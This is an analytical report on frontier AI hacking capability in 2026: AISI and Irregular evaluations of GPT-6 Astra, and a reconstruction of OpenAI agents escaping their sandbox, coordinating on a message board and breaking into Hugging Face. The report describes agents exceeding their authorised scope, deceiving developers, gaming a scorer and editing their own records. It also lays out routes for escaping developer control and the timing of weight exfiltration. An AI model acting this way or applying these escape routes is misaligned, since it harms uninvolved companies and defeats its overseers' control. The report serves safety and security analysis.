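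OpenAI's main evidence comes from two long experiments on widely used software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. They could intervene for safety and to check results, but they couldn't offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. In the other experiment, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system, meaning one set up to resist attack, within 12 hours.

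*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation, reports more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. The testers had planted no flaws, and Astra found several zero-days. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest tier, and no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. Astra did take control of a common browser's engine, but the browser's sandbox was switched off, so a real attack would have needed another exploit.

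OpenAI and Irregular therefore disagree on whether Astra can defeat hardened targets, which is the question that matters most for the rating. OpenAI's experiments may have succeeded because they gave the model so much time and so many helpers, but Irregular doesn't state how long its runs lasted. Irregular's difficulty tiers are also an uncertain guide to what is difficult for a model. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%.

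Both conditions in OpenAI's definition are about attacking, so a model can meet them without being able to stay hidden afterwards or run a copy of itself on the machines it has entered. Skill at attacking and skill at these other tasks don't necessarily improve together. Astra's average success in Irregular's long attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, but it scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with Sol's 51%.

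### A supply-chain attack that nobody asked for

In a supply-chain attack, intruders put malicious code into software that other people install. One successful attack can reach every user of that software, so the intruders don't have to break into each target separately.

AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would break into computer systems without being told to. The security test ran in a simulation, so the developers and software projects the models could reach weren't real. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

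Some of this looks like confusion about what was allowed. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The other two models never asked. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. The clearer instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, whereas clear instructions had removed nearly all the resistance in the shutdown tests.

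The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests. In one modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 9 September, it added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. AISI's simulation results, published less than three weeks later, showed a failure in another setting.

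AISI measured the 29.2% with the classifiers that normally block this activity switched off. The figure also counts completed attacks, so it reflects both willingness and skill, and a weaker model might try just as often but fail. However, AISI did find more unsanctioned attack activity of all kinds in Astra than in the other two models. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. It still thinks it's possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

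### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate work, management and research. It has protections that the earlier ranges lacked, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that checks the machines for malicious activity. Most importantly, nobody planted a route to the goal, which was to recover a credential for the main administrator account in the research section.

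Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Sol never succeeded, and the gap between it and the two Astra models is far too large to be luck. Twelve successes in a row don't prove perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still manage that about one time in twenty.

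The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Because there was no planted route, the models could not succeed just by recognising a familiar puzzle. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. It takes this as support for OpenAI's Critical rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report. AISI also acknowledges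 that progress in 2026 exceeded its forecasts, even though it kept raising them during the year.

### From a range to a real network

AISI lists many differences between Zero Energy and a live network, and the earlier ranges were further still from one.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | A real company's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted | None planted | None planted, but often old and neglected systems |
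| Automated defences | None | Present, with one important Windows protection off | Vary widely |
| People who respond to an attack | None | None | Vary widely |
| Starting point | Inside | Inside, by mistake, without credentials | Usually outside |
| Cloud services and real users | None | None | Usually both |

AISI meant the models in Zero Energy to start outside and work their way in, but a misconfiguration let them reach protected internal systems from the beginning. The result is therefore evidence about what a model can do once inside, and much weaker evidence about whether it can get in. The next version will test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

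Zero Energy largely answers the objection that ranges give the attacker a known layout and a puzzle with a prepared solution, but not the objection about defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The median run took 15 hours, which is a long time to experiment on a monitored network, and failed experiments tend to leave traces. In the range, the models could make mistakes without being stopped, whereas a security team might have acted on them.

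Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks a better control program, a larger budget or human guidance could each improve the results. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. An agent looking for compute doesn't need to break into any particular company, so it can skip the well-defended ones. At $168 per run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, so money would not be much of an obstacle for an agent or criminal with a modest budget.

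Making many attempts helps an attacker less when each one risks discovery. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance of exposing the whole operation. The chance of making a hundred attempts without exposure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a thousand attempts, it is 0.004%. A criminal gang that steals something on each visit may accept this risk, since it profits before anyone notices. The risk is worse for an AI system that has to keep its machines, because it could lose them once it is discovered.

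The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, which are meant to block hacking requests from criminals who rent the public version of a model. People often cite their removal as reassurance, but it is less reassuring about an AI system that acts against its developer, because developers run models without the usual safeguards during tests. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they were not active in the test where it happened.

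Safeguards can't be relied on for open-weight models, because anyone can run these models without them. AISI reports in the list of findings on its website that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, open-weight models would reach the level of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in the first half of 2027. AISI expects that comparable skills may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

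### Finding flaws before attackers do

People who maintain software can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers, human or AI, exploit them. After the browser and operating-system experiments, OpenAI had Astra write up the flaws and draft repairs, then informed the maintainers. Irregular is also reporting the zero-days from its tests. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform, and AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

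Whether this favours defenders depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as there is a working exploit, but defenders need more time because someone has to report the flaw, the maintainer has to write and release a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI can speed up the first two steps, but installation depends on millions of owners, many of whom have to test an update before using it.

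The available timings cover the attacks but not the repairs. Astra needed 12 hours for the operating system and 41 in total for the browser. OpenAI and Irregular were each still reporting some of the flaws they had found to maintainers when they published their results. OpenAI withheld the names of the products in its experiments because some systems might still lack the repair.

A published fix can also help attackers for a while, because it reveals where the flaw was. ExploitBench simulates this by giving the agent a known flaw and the code that fixed it. Astra's high scores suggest that a capable model can often use these to build a working attack. More frequent fixes therefore protect those who install them promptly, but may leave slower owners more exposed than before. This is why Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days.

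Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber skills. It planned to widen access for defenders later, and expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Hugging Face had already run into this problem in July, when the guardrails on American frontier models hindered its staff as they tried to analyse the attack on their systems. They used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead.

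Some systems will never get patches, because their makers have stopped supporting them or their owners have forgotten they exist. The NCSC advises taking systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly.

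## What AI agents did in real intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which, unlike the simulated networks, had staff who could respond to an attack and customers it could harm. There are three detailed accounts of the intrusion. Hugging Face reconstructed a timeline from logs, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI published a technical report on its own side of the events. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. The accounts aren't fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline and drew on METR's findings for its own report.

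### Early signs from May to July

OpenAI tests its agents in sandboxes with little or no internet access. When an agent needed a software package, it fetched a copy from Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Many agents shared an Artifactory server and login, so one agent could find what another had left there.

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files it couldn't access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it if they found it. The next day, others found such notes and added their own, and these grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and some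 cases of forbidden internet access. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network and raised an alert. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call responders still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

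The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in, and took the server offline. They rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

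### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July and kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through it. Late that evening, an agent whose task was impossible started what became the main message board. OpenAI had intended all of these agents to work in isolation, but according to METR, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages three hours after the board's first message.

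On 9 July, the agents gained a base outside OpenAI by taking over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that anyone could have run code there and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents also stored files in an account on another outside service, using a login that was already public. In all, OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents accessed four accounts on four outside services in the Hugging Face incident, and that they only read data in two of those accounts.

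The agents therefore attacked Hugging Face partly from a third company's machines. The models that chose each action stayed on OpenAI's processors.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 the next morning, another attempt got a Hugging Face server to return confidential settings, including production credentials. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

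By the end, the agents had run code on 41 production workers, the programs that process the datasets users upload. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. On some workers they installed a control program that checked for new instructions every five seconds. This resembled a small botnet controlled by a model running elsewhere.

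The agents did much less damage to customers than this access would have allowed. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached released software.

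OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and about 700 took part in the attack. Agents that had found the main board usually joined in. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active there before the attack quickly joined it.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, including preparations. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 28% of them were on 9 and 10 July, before any agent had got into the company's systems. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 recovered actions, or one every 11 seconds on average.

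### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when the language model it uses to sort security alerts linked several signals and flagged it. In its disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face says that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving the hour, and that the agents had spread through its clusters over the preceding weekend. The agents lost their access on Monday 13 July, and their last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and had Modal close off the outside base. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

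Most of the attackers had already stopped by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face therefore expelled a much smaller group than the one that had broken in, so its success is weaker evidence of how a defender would do against the full group.

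OpenAI learned a week later that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity around Artifactory. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the break-in, which is how OpenAI made the connection (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

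The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The last related version of the research model kept running until 29 July.

| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory, 26 May | OpenAI contains them, 20 July | 55 days |
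| Alert about network scanning, 27 June | Artifactory server taken offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Alert about network scanning, 27 June | OpenAI contains the agents, 20 July | 23 days |
| Rebuilt server comes online, 6 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 47 hours |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | Alert that leads to containment, 19 July | 11 days |
| Hugging Face server first returns confidential data, 11 July | Last recovered action, 13 July | 58 hours |
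| Hugging Face cuts the agents off, 13 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, 20 July | 7 days |

skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's own estimate of roughly two and a half days, which agrees with the 58 hours. OpenAI took far longer, although the agents were running on its own machines and it had warnings. After 27 June, much of the delay came from the decisions to let the run continue and to resume testing so soon after the break-in.

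### The purpose of the attack

Both companies first concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their tests. But after reading what the agents wrote, METR and Redwood think the agents broke in mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them.

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the assigned flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and inferred that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs that would reveal how the scoring worked.

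The agents broke into another company to get past that check, which OpenAI wasn't running. According to METR, they could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first evening.

METR's evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. METR used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely, and notes that the two motives are often hard to tell apart because an agent might seek another run's records to study the scoring.

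The impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI reports a count of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that worked longer on a problem were also more likely to join the board.

Training had made such behaviour more likely. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training took place during the weeks when the first message board was in use. When OpenAI reviewed the training, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased over time because the model had sometimes earned rewards for them. In one case, an agent that was supposed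 to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it, and the training process scored this as a success.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were trying to survive. METR describes several that volunteered for experiments likely to crash their own runs so that the others could learn something. One agent still had a very large budget of computing time when others urged it to end its run early for such an experiment. It agreed, reasoning that its own task was probably already lost. This fits the condition for resistance described earlier, since an agent that expects to fail has little to gain by staying on. It also shows a weakness in treating each agent as a separate actor with one task, because hundreds of agents can share a goal and keep pursuing it after any one of them stops. Many agents shared discoveries that could not help their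 own score, and wrote that they were doing it for their peers or the "collective".

The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. A few hesitated, and one declined to take part because the activity looked malicious. Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first complied. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered reporting the activity to a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to do so. Some agents also altered parts of their own activity records, mainly to deceive the automated scorer.

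METR's access was unusually good but limited. OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed on the seven questions with METR. It could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. METR didn't notice the model lying but could not rule out deception, and it found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

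### Which of the six steps the agents completed

The evidence is clearest for intrusion. Agents got into OpenAI's own research systems, a Modal customer's application and Hugging Face's production clusters, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI describes the victims as "hardened production environments", but some of the defences were weaker than that suggests. The agents also relied on publicly exposed logins and an application that anyone could use. Those weaknesses are common, and an agent looking for computers to take over would look for them too.

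The agents' behavior only partly fits the motive step. They were motivated enough to break the rules for days and attack an uninvolved company, but not by a wish to keep running or gain compute. OpenAI was already supplying them with plenty of compute.

There is no evidence that any model's weights left OpenAI, although the agents sent commands to outside systems. OpenAI's account of what the agents took lists credentials, code and datasets, but no weights. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research-model family. METR could not independently confirm that no weights had left, because its investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach.

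Agents came closest to the weights on 19 July, after the Hugging Face attack was over. A different unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, was running in a separate test. Its agents found key material that earlier agents had left on Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. They then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and obtained access tokens for the services that manage its secrets and user permissions. An agent trying to steal weights might well have started with that access. OpenAI doesn't describe these agents as looking for weights, and its monitoring tool raised the alert that day.

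The agents did not secure compute to run themselves on. The accounts describe them running commands and small control programs on other people's systems, but not installing a language model there. If OpenAI had stopped serving the models on 11 July, the attack would have stopped too, except for any scripts still running on the victims' machines.

The agents went unnoticed for long periods, but they might not have if people had been looking for them. In METR's transcripts, they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely about hiding from humans. They also wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could have read at any time. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

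No agent is known to have kept running after its run ended. Agents normally stopped when they submitted their task. Some left behind scripts that sent one last piece of information to the board, but the scripts didn't contain the model. When Hugging Face revoked the credentials, the few remaining agents that METR quotes did not try to regain access. One considered creating a new credential but decided to wait. Another thought the error message meant the service was overloaded, and also waited. A third posted to the board that the login no longer worked.

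Later agents used what earlier ones left behind. After 13 July, a new set of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted its methods, including signing messages to prove who had sent them. The key material that gave agents administrator access on 19 July was also left over from earlier activity. These later agents existed only because OpenAI kept launching new ones, so this isn't the kind of survival the scenario requires. But defenders who stop every attacking agent can still face the same attack again if they leave the agents' notes and keys in place.

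### Other real systems that agents entered

OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face logins at least twice before July. On 13 May, an agent in training used a login that was already public to search for a missing file. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run found six exposed user logins, created a repository with them and set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service, through which they reached the rest of the internet. OpenAI has found no connection between this activity and the July attack. On 28 July, it also reported that agents in other tests had used a few more exposed accounts on public services, but that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

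Other developers and testers have had incidents. In one, the UK AI Security Institute's agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. METR says agents from other companies have also built improvised message boards. Unlike many of the year's other test agents, those that attacked Hugging Face first had to break out of a sandbox, and they then got much deeper into the company's systems than a single user account would have allowed.

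### Careless containment or a warning

Much in OpenAI's own report supports Vishal Misra's view that the agents were in badly secured sandboxes and did what their training had taught them. The company gave thousands of agents impossible tasks and trained one model to be exceptionally persistent. It connected all the agents to one server with a shared login and switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. It saw an early version of the problem and resumed testing within two days of taking the server offline. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents attacked out-of-scope systems less than one-hundredth as often when OpenAI used the control program and instructions from its commercial products.

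Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and was also, in his words, "an experiment that escaped the lab". One of his readers replied that prosecutors had proved Morris's intent, and that proving OpenAI's would be harder because its conduct looks more like recklessness.

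The case for treating the incident as a warning rests on what the agents did after containment failed. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, organise, or recruit one another. METR, whose investigators included Ajeya Cotra, thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. It is less sure how much coordination helped overall, since the agents sometimes got in each other's way and never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and expects criminals to build such groups on purpose.

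These two readings are compatible, but they lead to different forecasts. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, and their training and impossible tasks explain why they tried. If containment was the main problem, better sandboxes and closer monitoring should prevent most repeats. If agents will attack outsiders whenever a task seems to call for it, safety depends on every developer getting containment right every time, including during tests with the safeguards off. Even after a hundredfold reduction, a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once can still expect some attempts, and in July a single agent started the board that hundreds of others joined.

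## Getting out of the developer's reach

Breaking into other computers doesn't protect a hosted model from its developer, who can still refuse the agent's requests. OpenAI used this power in July after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused its frontier models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, so it could stop the dangerous agents without first identifying them. The pause delayed OpenAI's own research, so it doesn't show how quickly a company would switch off a model that customers pay for.

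### Four ways to persist

An AI system could try to outlast its developer's decision in four ways.

| Way to persist | Where the model runs | Who can still stop it | Has the same system survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of the developer's hardware | The developer's data centres | The developer | Yes, until the developer finds it |
| Use through someone else's account | The developer's data centres | The developer, or the account's owner | Yes, if the developer sells access to that model |
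| Exfiltration of the weights | Other people's hardware | Whoever owns or hosts that hardware | Yes |
| Handing the goal to an open-weight model | Other people's hardware | Whoever owns or hosts that hardware | No, only the goal has |

AI companies run many agents on their own networks, so a few extra ones could pass as authorised. METR calls a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined shutdown effort. This assessment predates the Hugging Face attack and GPT-6 Astra, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become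 much more plausible within months.

A rogue deployment already has access to the weights and GPUs, so it doesn't need to move anything, but it is vulnerable because the developer owns them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. In a developer's own data centre, that could mean control of the accounts that staff use to stop jobs. The developer could still cut the power, but that would be much more disruptive.

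An agent could instead run its control program on a hijacked computer and pay for its requests with a customer's stolen credential. The requests would arrive among those of ordinary customers, and the agent would need a new account whenever the developer closed the old one. This works only for models that customers can use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which no customer account could have reached. Customers also get the version with safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI has added monitoring that automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised, which ends the task if the requests come from a customer's own software.

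Of these options, only exfiltration both preserves the same model and ends the developer's ability to stop it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the policy research organisation RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only compute and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights and might be possible to infer from them. An escaping system would also need its control program and any records it relies on, but these are small. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites leaks at Meta and Mistral, where people rather than AI systems leaked the models.

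An agent can hand its goal to an open-weight model without stealing anything. It writes down what it was trying to do and what it has learned, then starts the other model with that text. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The agent's text might be only a few kilobytes, so a limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't stop it. The text could also include ways to improve the successor, since RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some valuable AI techniques can be passed on in a brief conversation.

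Whether this counts as survival depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. A system that valued its own existence would gain nothing from a successor, but one that values only an outcome loses less by being shut down if a capable successor will pursue that outcome. By the inequality given earlier, it then has less reason to resist. The developer could switch off a cooperative model and find that another model, outside its control, was still pursuing the goal. But the successor might refuse the goal or misunderstand it, and it would probably be weaker, since open-weight models still lag behind closed ones. The best evidence that such a handover can work is that later OpenAI agents found the July message board and adopted its methods, but those agents came from the same company and had similar tasks.

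### How long a terabyte takes to leave

To steal a model over a network, an intruder has to transfer a very large file. A one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, it takes about 9.3 days.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte, because models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to four bits. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, that halves the file. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will round the weights this way.

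| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for the 4-bit version | Amount that leaves in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 450 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 4.5 gigabytes |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 143 years | 400 kilobytes |

RAND also warns that part of a model, perhaps a quarter of its weights, might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends treating the model file as at most a tenth of its actual size. On that assumption, copying out a terabyte model under a limit of 10 megabits a second would take only 22 hours.

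A limit in this range gives the developer time to notice a theft. Anthropic explained in its May 2025 announcement of stronger protections that the weights are so large that stealing them creates unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. The slower the developer's response, the lower the limit has to be. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the activity. In that hour, a connection of 1 gigabit a second could carry 90% of the 4-bit version, while one of 10 megabits a second could carry about 1%.

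In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for eleven days before the alert that led to their containment. That is long enough to move a terabyte, even at 10 megabits a second.

A much lower limit doesn't depend on quick detection. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts researchers' code and data but sends back no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. It also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher, for at most about 50 accounts. Stealing a one-terabyte file would take 83 years with one account but 20 months with all 50, or two months if a tenth of the file is enough. The quota is therefore much weaker against an intruder that collects credentials, as the agents in July did.

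The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. One difficulty is that a hosted model has to send out its answers. A popular service that produced a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send out a terabyte of text in less than three days, so a cap on total traffic low enough to protect the weights would also shut down the service. For this case, RAND suggests restricting the type of traffic, so that the machines serving customers accept only text and return only the model's output.

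Limits on network traffic only address exfiltration. They don't affect a rogue deployment on the developer's own machines, a hijacked customer account or a successor with open weights, because none of these requires moving the developer's weights.

### How developers guard the weights

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Level 5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND considered Level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Level 3 calls for two independent layers of security, Level 4 for four and Level 5 for eight.

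**Access control** limits who can reach the weights and what they can do with them. At Level 3, even authorised staff work through software that makes copying difficult, and no more than 20 people can make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people have access, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable.

**Approval by two people** means that one compromised account isn't enough to get the weights. According to Anthropic's report on the May 2025 protections, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. The key is a real obstacle for an AI agent, which can steal a password but can't press a button on a physical device. Code review is a weaker protection. Anthropic requires extra reviews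 for some changes to the code around its weights and security systems, but it uses Claude to help review routine changes, and that help isn't independent if the suspected intruder is also Claude.

**Confidential computing** protects weights while a model is running. Developers normally encrypt stored weights but have to decrypt them in memory to run the model, and someone with full control of the machine could read them there. With confidential computing, the hardware keeps the memory encrypted and gets the key only after proving that it is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. It would help against an intruder with administrator access to a cluster, which OpenAI's agents obtained on 19 July, but it wouldn't stop the intruder from sending requests to the model.

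RAND wrote these levels with human attackers in mind, and a capable AI agent doesn't clearly fit any of them. It may have an insider's access, which suggests Level 3. But RAND warns that an attacker with many zero-days can get past software monitoring and a modest number of security layers, and in 2024 RAND expected only states to have that many. Astra found several zero-days in a few weeks of testing, so Level 3 may be too low for a developer whose own agents have Astra's skills. At Level 4, developers also use hardware to enforce limits at the most critical points, including limits on outgoing traffic.

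### What the companies claim and what outsiders have checked

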